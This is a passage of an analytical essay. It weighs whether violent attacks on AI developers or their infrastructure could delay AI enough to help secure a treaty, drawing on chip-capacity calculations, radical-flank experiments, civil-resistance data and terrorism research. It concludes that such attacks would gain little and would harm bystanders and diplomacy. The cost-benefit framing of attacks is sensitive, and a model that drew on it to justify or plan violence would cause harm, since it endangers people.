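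The nine-month figure is for new chips, but the calculation needs the growth of all chips in use. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling in slightly under nine months, so the answer hardly changes. The shorter delays in the table come from an older estimate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The hypothetical 18-month column shows what would happen if the boom slowed.

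The calculation assumes a single loss, after which capacity grows from the lower level at the same percentage rate. If manufacturers instead deliver all the chips they had planned, the delay shrinks each month. A year after a 20 percent loss, the world would be about one month behind its original path rather than three. A year after a 5 percent loss, it would be about eight days behind.

The calculation also assumes that AI progress keeps pace with total capacity. But researchers would keep finding more efficient methods during a shortage, so AI would probably lose less time than the chip supply. However, treating all chips alike understates the setback for the company that loses them. The 20 percent case is far beyond what a private attacker could plausibly do, and a loss that large would more likely come from a war or a natural disaster.

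Studies differ on how long losing equipment slows research. Waldinger also examined the Allied bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Destroying 10 percent of a department's facilities reduced its output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect of losing 10 percent of its scientists, and the reduction did not last. But science now relies much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1940s. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment produced substantially less afterward, and the decline persisted.

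The second finding is evidence that some machines are hard to replace. AI chips seem to fall between the two cases. They are expensive and scarce, but factories make them in large numbers to standard designs, so a laboratory that loses some can buy more, whereas an instrument that a scientist has spent years adapting may have no equivalent for sale. Developers can also store copies of a trained model in several places, so they would not necessarily lose it along with the machines.

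Some critics of the case against violence ask why it focuses on researchers when the industry also depends on physical infrastructure. They have a point, because some parts of the AI industry are much more concentrated than its workforce, and a concentrated business takes longer to replace than an employee. Yudkowsky's argument about replacement is weakest here, so the case against attacking infrastructure has to rely more on the harm attacks would do. Hospitals, emergency services and banks share some of the computing facilities that AI companies use, and an outage could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

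### Whether a short delay would be enough

In an online discussion of violence and AI, one participant argued that attackers would only have to slow AI companies down, not stop them. If an international agreement is possible but needs time, the argument went, a cyberattack that disrupts research might provide that time. Another participant replied that even a very successful cyberattack might gain a week while setting diplomacy back by years. Both figures are guesses, but any time gained by delaying research does have to be weighed against the delay to diplomacy.

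Yudkowsky's claim that partial success achieves almost nothing does not answer this objection by itself. A month's delay would matter very little if everyone died anyway, but it could matter a great deal if governments might sign a treaty in that time, so the value of a delay depends on the chance that somebody uses it well.

Suppose superintelligence will arrive in five years unless governments agree to ban it, and the chance of agreement is small and the same each month. An attack that delayed superintelligence by 20 days would lengthen the time available by about 1 percent. It would do more harm than good if it also reduced the monthly chance of agreement by slightly more than 1 percent of its value, for example from 1 percent to 0.988 percent. For a three-month delay, the break-even reduction is about 5 percent. If only one year is left, the break-even reductions are about 5 percent for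 20 days and 19 percent for three months, because each delay is a larger share of the remaining time.

So the objection is stronger for people who think very little time remains. Even then, an attack would be worthwhile only if it left diplomacy nearly undamaged, and attackers cannot control how governments respond. A chip shortage would also slow some of the work the delay is supposed to help, because researchers studying how to control advanced AI need chips to run it.

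A law can keep growth slow, which a one-time loss cannot do. If a law held capacity growth to 50 percent a year instead of a doubling every nine months, capacity would be more than 13 months behind its original path after two years, and the gap would keep widening. A single 20 percent loss would put it at most three months behind.

### Local laws and resignations

The argument that removing one company is useless because others will carry on may seem to apply equally to a city banning data centers or a researcher resigning. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says a state that bans a data center might keep its electricity cheaper for a while, but would not prevent the end of the world. He also agrees with AI researchers who say that giving up their salaries would not help humanity much because others would take their places, although he leaves open whether that excuses them.

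Some of his readers think he is too dismissive of local efforts, and his own experience partly supports them. When supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, which extended the proposal's reach and made it more useful. Other legislatures can also copy a law, and governments can use it as a starting point for a treaty.

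AI computing power is also concentrated enough that two governments could regulate most of it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A ban in one country would leave the other free to continue, which is why Yudkowsky wants a treaty. Even so, a national law can cover far more of the industry than a city's refusal to allow one building.

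A resignation delays AI very little if the company quickly hires someone equally good. It can still inform the public if the person explains their reasons, and it may persuade colleagues to leave too. The reduction in risk through delay (*b* above) is close to zero for a resignation or a lawful local ban, as it is for most attacks. Lawful acts differ from attacks in *c*, the increase in risk through other effects, which is probably small for lawful acts and may be negative if they build support for a treaty. People can also have moral reasons to stop taking part in work they consider dangerous, even if someone replaces them.

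Replaceability also depends on how many people act. A company would replace any one of several thousand researchers, but it could not replace all of them at once. Similarly, a country that stops alone may lose the work to another, but if every country with advanced chips stops under the same treaty, the work cannot move elsewhere.

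## Experiments on violent tactics and public support

An attack would probably delay AI development very little, so the case against it depends heavily on how people react. A treaty or a strict law on AI needs public support, and an attack could change that support in ways the attacker did not intend. Researchers have studied such reactions by describing protest groups to people and asking their opinion of each group. The groups mostly campaign on animal rights or the environment, so applying the results to AI takes some judgment.

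A movement's *radical flank* is the part that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. A *negative radical flank effect* occurs when the radicals reduce support for the movement's moderates, and a positive one occurs when they increase it. In five experiments published between 2022 and 2025, the moderates either gained support or saw no clear change. By contrast, people who warn that violence would discredit everyone worried about AI are predicting a negative effect.

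"Support" can mean support for the attackers, for the moderates or for the cause, so this does not make violence popular. An attack could disgust people and make peaceful campaigners look sensible by comparison without changing opinion about an AI treaty.

### Guilt by association and contrast

People who know little about a movement may judge all of it by its most noticeable members. Someone who reads that an attacker feared extinction from AI may start to think that a peaceful group with the same fear is also dangerous. Psychologists call this *assimilation*, because the judgment of one group moves toward the judgment of the other.

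Radicals can also change how people see moderates, through a *contrast* effect. A group that lobbies legislators looks reasonable next to activists who throw stones at cars, even if its own tactics haven't changed. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with the group and become more willing to support it.

Both can happen in the same reader, and an experiment measures only the net effect. That effect could depend on details such as whether people read about the two groups together and whether the groups seem connected.

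### Support for the moderates

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the two mechanisms against each other in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about and rated one group, then did the same for a second. The second group was always peaceful and had the same description for everyone. The researchers independently varied whether the first group's tactics and goals were moderate or radical. They randomly assigned participants to these versions, so differences in ratings of the second group should come from what people had read about the first.

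The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. In the moderate version, activists held marches and teach-ins. In the radical version, they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, and threw animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. In some cases they also advocated violence against farmers. The second group held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches.

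The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. Here the radicals had damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars, while the peaceful group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and ran local training programs.

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the first experiment, its average support was 2.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.94 when it used moderate tactics. But support for the peaceful group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, it rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and participants also became more willing to attend the peaceful group's events or sign its petitions. The effect did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

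Both gains are small, with a *d* of about 0.14. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. With a *d* of this size, a random person who had read about the radicals would rate the peaceful group higher than a random person who had not about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

The gain seems to come from contrast. After reading about radical tactics, participants saw the peaceful group's own tactics as less radical and identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues measured these responses but did not manipulate them, so they cannot rule out that people identified with the group because they already supported it. The second experiment also gave slight evidence of guilt by association. Participants who had read about the radicals thought other people supported the peaceful group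 more, and once the researchers adjusted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative.

Radical goals reduced support for the first group even more than radical tactics did, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the first experiment. Unlike radical tactics, they had no clear effect on support for the peaceful group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

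*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports different results in Britain and the United States. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger and a smaller protest group. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third only the smaller group was violent.

The British article described a dispute over sustainable food at a university. The violent group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful, a difference of *d* = 0.50. The violent group was about equally unpopular whether or not it appeared alongside a peaceful one.

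The American article was about a campaign against fracking. The violent group's demonstration turned into a riot, and its members vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This time support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a gain small enough that chance could explain it. Support for the violent group was lower when the movement also had a peaceful group (1.91) than when the whole movement was violent (2.70). Among people who sympathized with environmental causes, the peaceful group did gain support, so Dasch and colleagues suspected that a larger sample would have shown a gain overall.

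One possible reason for the difference is that the American article said the two groups had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues raise this explanation but did not test it, and the two studies also differed in country, issue and kind of violence.

The large British result may not be typical. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated that study with 127 Americans and found practically no gain for the moderates. The sample had a good chance of revealing an effect as large as the British one. Detecting a *d* of 0.14 equally reliably would take about 1,600 people, so the replication does not contradict the smaller gains that Simpson and colleagues found.

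| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | No |
| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03 | No |

Weighting the five results by number of participants gives an average of about 0.17. The figure is rough because the experiments used different materials, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that radicals always harm moderates. That claim alone is therefore a weak argument against violence.

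### Support for the people who use violence

Violence greatly reduced support for the attackers themselves in both of Dasch and colleagues' studies. The smaller group's support was more than one standard deviation lower when it was violent and the other group was peaceful than when both were peaceful. This difference is several times the typical gain for moderates.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, defined as protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants gave less support to movements that used it. They tended to see the actions as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the activists and made them identify with the movement less. Blocking a highway counts as extreme under this definition, so some of the evidence is about disruption rather than violence.

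Even people who shared the activists' politics reacted this way. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up carloads of Trump supporters. An attacker therefore cannot count on approval from people who also fear AI.

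Activists seem to be poor judges of how extreme tactics affect public support. In a pilot study, the same researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. These activists believed that such action would increase popular support for their cause. If people considering an attack on an AI company share this belief, most of them will underestimate the harm, and even their average estimate will be too favorable. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse assumes instead that such errors cancel out.

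The meta-analysis *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 studies with 4,598 participants and found that outsiders supported nonviolent movements more than violent ones (*d* = 0.25). This figure measures the difference in support between the two strategies, which could arise because violence reduces support or because nonviolence increases it.

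Some of the studies had a control group, which helps to separate these explanations. Violence lowered support by 0.04 compared with the control groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a modest loss or a small gain. The pooled experiments therefore give good evidence that violence wins less support than nonviolence, but little evidence that it wins less than doing nothing.

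People also seem to prefer nonviolence for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, by Dahlum and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Nonviolent tactics earned a movement much more support than violent ones, mainly because respondents valued nonviolence in itself. Someone who attacked an AI developer would have trouble winning these people over by arguing that the attack worked.

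There are exceptions. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner found, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, that people were more willing to support violence by hypothetical movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom if they read that the movement had first tried nonviolence and failed. Willer has also suggested that protesters may keep their moral standing when they use force against a repressive dictatorship. AI companies are not dictatorships, but an attacker could easily claim that years of peaceful warnings had achieved nothing. Each law or safety commitment that peaceful campaigners win makes that excuse less convincing.

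### Support for the cause

Support for the cause matters most for someone who wants governments to restrict AI, and experiments conflict on whether extreme tactics reduce it. In five of Feinberg and colleagues' six experiments, negative reactions to extreme protest also reduced support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of people's prior views on the issue. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm. Participants who had read about radical tactics were no less willing to eat less meat, and no less supportive of climate policies, than the others.

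The difference may arise because Simpson and colleagues always described a peaceful group, so participants who disliked the radicals still had an acceptable way to support the cause. People who read only about extreme activists aren't shown such an alternative, and may turn against what the activists want. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

Even when radicals increase support for a moderate group, they may not increase support for its policies. Social Change Lab surveyed the British public around the time of a disruptive but nonviolent climate campaign and found that greater awareness of the radicals was associated with more support for a moderate group, but not for climate policies.

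Other researchers are more optimistic about disruption. In *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review of research on protest, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends on the audience and the goal. They argue that peaceful, lawful protest is best at getting sympathizers to join in, while disruptive and sometimes violent protest can make resistant people more willing to accept a change in policy, though the effects of these harsher tactics vary. Their example of violent protest is the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which led to more than 12,000 arrests. Politicians may make concessions to end unrest on that scale, but they can leave a lone attacker to the police.

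Another argument for extreme tactics is that they attract more publicity. In a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden points out that experimenters show every tactic to the same number of people, whereas news organizations cover dramatic acts far more. A protest that persuades a smaller share of the people who hear about it could still persuade more people in total.

The total change in support is roughly the number of people reached multiplied by the average change per person. Suppose a march reaches one million people and raises support by two points on a 100-point scale, while a road blockade reaches ten million and raises it by half a point. The blockade has 2.5 times the effect. But if an attack reaches 50 million people and lowers support by half a point, its wider reach makes the loss larger. Ozden's argument therefore works only for tactics that raise average support, and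 the pooled estimate for violence is slightly below zero. Attention also helps a cause less when it already gets some, and prominent scientists have been warning about AI for years.

### Applying the results to a real attack

The violence in these experiments was mild compared with the firebombing of Altman's home. Participants read about stones, vandalism, riots and an injured guard, and in many of the studies the activists did nothing worse than block a road. An attempted murder would probably lose the attackers more support. Its effect on moderates is harder to predict, because more shocking violence strengthens the contrast between them and the attackers but also gives people more reason to fear anyone who seems connected to it.

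Participants also answered within minutes of reading a short text. They risked nothing by saying they would attend an event, and they did not spend the following weeks hearing about the victim or watching politicians respond. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession may encourage people to contrast them. With a longer gap, people might be more likely to extend their opinion of the radicals to the moderates.

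The comparison may also be misleading. In all five flank experiments, the alternative to a radical group was a second peaceful group, so none measured how an attack affects a campaign that would otherwise have had the public's attention to itself.

The experiments also did not include opponents trying to persuade participants that the moderates and radicals were secretly the same. After a real attack, a company that opposes regulation, or a politician allied with it, would have a strong reason to make that claim. Simpson and colleagues think that if the claim succeeded, it could reduce the moderates' gain or even turn it into a loss. They expect the opposite if moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals. AI safety groups therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn violence clearly and before any attack happens.

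### A small movement in the news

Most people know that the climate movement includes both lobbyists and people who glue themselves to roads. Far fewer could name an organization that works on the danger of extinction from AI. Social Change Lab cautions that the positive effect it found may be strongest in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is much clearer.

An attack can make a peaceful group look better by contrast only to people who know the group exists. If a news report mentions the attacker's fear of extinction but no peaceful group, a reader who has never heard of one has nothing to compare the attacker with. That reader may come across a peaceful group months later and remember the attack. The experiments that tested this contrast gave every participant a full and rather flattering description of the moderates. People who first hear of AI safety through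 an attack are probably closer to participants who read only about extreme activists, who tended to support the cause less. Public opinion may also be easier to move on a new issue than on one that people have argued about for decades, such as abortion.

The groups concerned with AI are also hard for outsiders to tell apart. Stop AI and its peaceful rivals have similar names and make many of the same arguments. The person whose disappearance caused alarm in 2025 had been a leader of a group that professed nonviolence. If a shared past did reduce the moderates' gain in Dasch and colleagues' American study, links like these would put moderate AI groups at a disadvantage.

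Sharing beliefs with radicals may harm peaceful campaigners less than belonging to the same group. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, moderates gained at least as much support from radical tactics when the radicals' goals were moderate as when they were extreme. So sharing an attacker's fear of extinction need not discredit a peaceful campaigner, provided people can see that the campaigner is separate from the attacker.

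A movement does not need violence to make its peaceful advocates look reasonable by contrast. The British campaign that Social Change Lab studied blocked a motorway, and moderates still gained a few points of support in surveys. Feinberg and colleagues' results suggest that people who use such disruptive tactics lose support themselves, but these tactics do not require anyone to firebomb an occupied house.

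## What past campaigns show about violence and success

Historical studies examine what movements won, while survey experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading about a protest. AI safety advocates who argue for nonviolence, including members of Stop AI, often cite the historical finding that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

In their 2008 paper *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns that took place between 1900 and 2006. The major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan's prize-winning 2011 book of the same title made the result famous.

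### Campaigns against governments

Nearly all of these campaigns tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or create a new state. The data include a campaign only if it was a continuous effort with recognizable leaders, so a single riot does not qualify. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. It counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

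Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people are willing to join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a larger movement puts more pressure on a government. Violence against unarmed people can also turn the public against the government that orders it. Officials are more likely to change sides if the movement is not trying to kill them.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found that both kinds of campaign had become less successful.

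| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 percent of a country's population in the 1990s, but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Organizers came to rely on marches, which disrupt less than strikes, and more than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, puts more weight on governments, which now have better surveillance and face less foreign pressure over human rights. Thaler adds that armed resistance did better during the Cold War, when rebels could get more help from abroad.

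Peaceful protest is therefore no reliable route to success, but the recent decline gives no support to violence, whose record got worse too.

The more serious problem is that movements choose their tactics to suit their circumstances. If people take up arms mostly where peaceful protest is hopeless, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence doesn't reduce their chances of success. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this with statistical models that adjust for factors such as population and how repressive the government was.

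Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the printed table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote, those marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. Dworschak then tested a fuller model that did show an advantage, but adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the result insignificant. However, this model adjusts for the number of participants, which is part of how nonviolence is supposed to work. Without that adjustment, it takes more added failures to make the result insignificant, but other differences between campaigns that the model leaves out could still bias it.

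The data probably leave out some campaigns, because a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first month leaves less trace than a failed armed rebellion. Fabrice Lehoucq, another political scientist, listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data had overlooked. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

Missing campaigns cannot easily explain the whole gap in the raw figures. The original data contain 106 nonviolent campaigns, and it would take roughly 110 forgotten failures to lower their success rate from 53 percent to the 26 percent recorded for violent campaigns. It is still uncertain whether nonviolence caused the difference. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, go further and argue that the book misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence. Chenoweth's website now has an erratum and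 corrected tables dated April 2026.

Neither critique found that violence works better than nonviolence. An advocate can still say that violent campaigns have a poor record, but not that research has proved nonviolence twice as effective.

### Peaceful movements with an armed flank

If one person attacked an AI developer, the campaign for AI safety would still be a peaceful movement, but with a violent fringe. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied movements of this kind in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* They examined 106 nonviolent campaigns to see whether those with an armed group fighting alongside them did better than the rest.

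Armed flanks, meaning armed groups active alongside a nonviolent campaign, had no positive effect on success overall. Campaigns that had them tended to attract fewer participants, and lower participation went with a lower chance of success. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, the overall link between armed flanks and success was too weak to distinguish from chance, but armed groups that emerged from within a campaign appeared to reduce its chances.

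Chenoweth and Schock's case studies are more mixed. They conclude that violent flanks seriously damaged the 1988 uprising in Burma and the campaign against apartheid in South Africa from 1952 to 1961. In the later South African campaign, from 1983 to 1994, and in the Philippines in the 1980s, violence both helped and hurt.

Causation could also run the other way, since frustrated members of a movement that fails to attract people may turn to arms. But if armed flanks greatly helped moderates, some sign of it should have appeared in a century of campaigns. The small gains for moderates in survey experiments were in sympathy, and a movement can become more popular without getting what it wants.

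### Rain, riots and votes

In a *natural experiment*, chance determines which people or places are exposed to something, roughly as if a researcher had tossed a coin. Rain is useful for studying protest because it keeps people at home, and the weather in a particular week has little to do with how a place was already going to vote.

Riots broke out in more than 100 American cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used rainfall that month to estimate how the riots affected the presidential election in November. For example, suppose rain made a nearby riot 20 percentage points less likely, and the Republican share of the white vote was one point lower in rainy counties. If rain affected votes only by preventing riots, a riot would have raised the Republican share by 1 divided by 0.2, or five points.

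Wasow's estimates range from 1.5 to 7.9 percent, and he concludes that the riots probably tipped the election to Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order. He also found that the Democratic vote share rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. That result is weaker evidence of cause because it comes from comparing similar counties without using rainfall.

The method depends on rain affecting the vote only through its effect on protest. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so a thousand counties do not provide a thousand independent observations, and a wet region may differ politically from a dry one for reasons that go back decades.

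Researchers can check for this by repeating the calculation with dates on which nobody protested. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam and colleagues did so for the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009, using 627 other dates. Rain on the day of the rallies predicted later votes better than rain on almost any of those dates. *Weather to Protest*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests by Klein Teeselink and Melios, did much worse on this check, because rain also seemed to predict the vote in six of nine periods before or after the main protests. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that this is because a wet June often follows a wet spring. That may be right, but it means the rainfall result alone can't establish what the protests did.

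Wasow's estimate is also imprecise. One version puts the loss among white voters at 5.6 points, with an error range from under one point to more than ten. It is fairly believable that there was a loss, but much less so that it was close to 5.6 points.

Muñoz and Anduiza also relied on a coincidence of timing in *"If a fight starts, watch the crowd"* (2019). A survey was under way in Barcelona in May 2016 when riots broke out after squatters were evicted from a former bank. The survey asked about 15-M, a mostly peaceful movement against austerity that had filled Spanish squares in 2011. Support for 15-M was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots began than among those interviewed before. Support hardly differed among the movement's core supporters, so the drop came from everyone else.

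People who answer the door in the second week of a survey may differ from those who answer in the first, and the drop may not have lasted. Still, this is a large negative radical flank effect outside the laboratory. Most of the people who had filled those squares took no part in the riots, but the movement lost support anyway. Seeing a real riot on the local news apparently reduced support, although reading a paragraph about stone-throwing in an online experiment had not.

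### Terrorism and political demands

A campaign of attacks on AI developers would be closer to terrorism than to a riot. The best-known estimate of how often terrorism works comes from Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), which examined 28 groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organizations. Abrahms judged that the groups had achieved three of the 42 policy goals he identified, a success rate of 7 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth cite this rate alongside their own figures.

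Abrahms defined success generously, counting partial successes and crediting terrorism even where other factors had contributed. But he counted only political outcomes, so a group that gained publicity or recruits had not succeeded unless it also got the policy it wanted.

The choice of groups made violence look less successful. A list of active enemies of the United States leaves out groups that had already won, such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, which used terrorism and guerrilla war against France and won independence in 1962. Many of the listed groups also had aims, such as destroying a state, that they would probably have failed to achieve by any method.

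All three successes among the 42 goals belonged to Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, which Abrahms classed as attacking mainly military targets. By his count, groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their goals. He thinks people infer what a group wants from what it does, so when a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy society and sees no point in offering concessions.

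Robert Pape reached nearly the opposite conclusion about suicide attacks. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), he found that six of 11 completed campaigns between 1980 and 2001 were followed by significant policy changes in the attackers' favor. He and Abrahms disagree partly because Pape counted moves such as a partial withdrawal of troops as successes, whereas Abrahms measured results against a group's declared aims. Abrahms also objected that 10 of the 11 campaigns targeted just three countries (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey).

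*Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) is harder to dismiss. It compared parts of Israel that suffered more attacks between 1988 and 2006 with parts that suffered fewer. Attacks made local residents more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, although beyond a certain level of violence, further attacks made them less willing. Attacks also increased the vote for right-wing parties, but those parties had moved toward concessions. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014) found that governments in African civil wars were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions.

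So terrorism has sometimes worked. In these studies, though, the attackers belonged to organizations that could keep fighting for years, and their opponents could give them something specific, such as land or a seat at the negotiating table.

### Other cases in which violence may have worked

Riots have sometimes been followed by the changes rioters wanted. The US House of Representatives passed the Fair Housing Act on April 10, 1968, six days after King's assassination, while soldiers were still in the streets of Washington. The Senate had already passed it in March, and nobody can separate the effect of the riots from the effect of King's death. Wasow thinks the riots got Nixon elected, but they may also have helped pass the Act.

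The best modern evidence for a riot helping its cause comes from Los Angeles in 1992. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) compared local votes on education funding before and after the riot and found a marked shift toward liberal policies, probably because the riot led both Black and white residents to register and vote. Many of these new voters were still voting more than a decade later.

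This finding and Wasow's could both be true. Enos and colleagues studied voters in and around one liberal city, many of whom shared the rioters' anger at the acquittal of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. Wasow's result is about white voters across much of the country. Violence may rouse sympathizers nearby while frightening people further away, and which effect matters more depends on whose support the campaign needs.

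Protests against the Vietnam War also support the case for disruption. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* describes McAdam and Su's study of votes in Congress between 1965 and 1973. Disruptive protests, which often included violence or property damage, were associated with more votes for peace, though they seemed to slow the pace of voting. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in such findings. The study is also observational, and the war itself may have influenced both the protests and the votes.

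According to Chenoweth and Schock, William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945 found that moderate groups did no better when more militant groups shared their cause. But the few groups that used violence themselves won more than average. Gamson thought these tended to be confident groups that were already gaining ground, so their violence was as much a result of their success as a cause of it.

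*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), a natural experiment on assassination attempts against national leaders, is probably the closest match to the case of a lone attacker. Whether an attempt kills its target is often a matter of luck, so the study compared what happened to countries after successful and failed attempts. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on a country's institutions.

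A lone assassin can therefore change history, at least where a system of government depends on one ruler. But an AI company's work would probably survive the death of its chief executive, much as a democracy survives the death of a president.

### Whether bias hides the opposite result

Some critics suspect that researchers would not look for evidence that political violence works, or would not publish it. The suspicion has some basis, since the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, a foundation that promotes nonviolent resistance, funded the original comparison of campaigns, and Stephan worked there. Chase (2018) reports that Chenoweth asked whether the foundation's founder would accept a result favoring violence, and Stephan said he would.

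Chenoweth began the research believing in the strategic logic of armed struggle, according to Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. That doesn't rule out a later bias toward nonviolence, particularly after the book made its authors famous. The errors that Crabtree and Holbein allege all favored the book's thesis, and the full set of corrections took 15 years to appear.

Publication bias may also affect the survey experiments. In their meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues found a larger advantage for nonviolence in published studies (*d* = 0.39) than in dissertations and conference papers (0.22). But the difference disappeared once they adjusted for the kinds of protest the studies described, so publication bias may not explain it.

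But the taboo is not strong enough to suppress the opposite finding. The studies of Israeli opinion, the Los Angeles riot and the assassination of autocrats all appeared in leading journals, and academics have an incentive to publish surprising results. A bias against such work is a reason to trust confident claims about backlash a little less, but it does not make up for the lack of evidence that attacks on AI developers would help.

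### How closely these cases resemble an attack on an AI developer

None of these studies is about people who use violence to get a worldwide treaty on a technology. Several differences between that case and the ones studied make an attack on AI developers look less likely to succeed than past violence.

Governments make concessions to end riots and rebellions, but they can simply arrest a lone attacker. Since no organization controls other potential attackers, a government that gave in would have no reason to think the attacks would stop.

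Violence has also worked best when one government could grant the demand. France could leave Algeria without another country's agreement. An AI treaty needs at least the United States and China, and firebombing a developer in San Francisco puts no pressure on the Chinese government.

Most of the people who have to be persuaded are not sympathizers. A treaty would need the support of many voters and officials who have never thought much about extinction, and in Barcelona only the movement's core supporters forgave the violence. The Climate Emergency Fund cites an experiment in which Belgian politicians read invented news stories about protests and moved furthest toward the protesters' position when the protest was large and its message united. An attack by one person lacks both numbers and unity, since most others who share the attacker's fear condemn it. The likely victims are also civilians,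 and attacks on civilians had the least success in Abrahms's data.

The data on campaigns exclude movements that only want a change in policy, even the American civil rights movement, so they can't give a success rate for people seeking AI laws. Peaceful campaigners may have poor odds too. A review of research on social movements, which the Climate Emergency Fund also cites, found that movements have particular difficulty with military matters and with issues where a lot of money or power is at stake. AI involves all of these, which would be a reason for pessimism about any method, including violence.

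White Americans who voted for law and order in 1968 were also reacting partly to the rioters' race. Voters today might react less strongly to violence in a white-collar dispute about software, or more strongly if they saw the attacker as part of a doomsday cult.

The difference in scale also limits how well the studies apply. The riots of 1968 spread across the country and killed dozens of people, while the attack on Altman's home burned a gate. One such attack might have no measurable effect on an election, so the historical estimates of backlash probably overstate its effect. They become more relevant if attacks continue.

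## How attacks could turn AI into a security matter and speed the race

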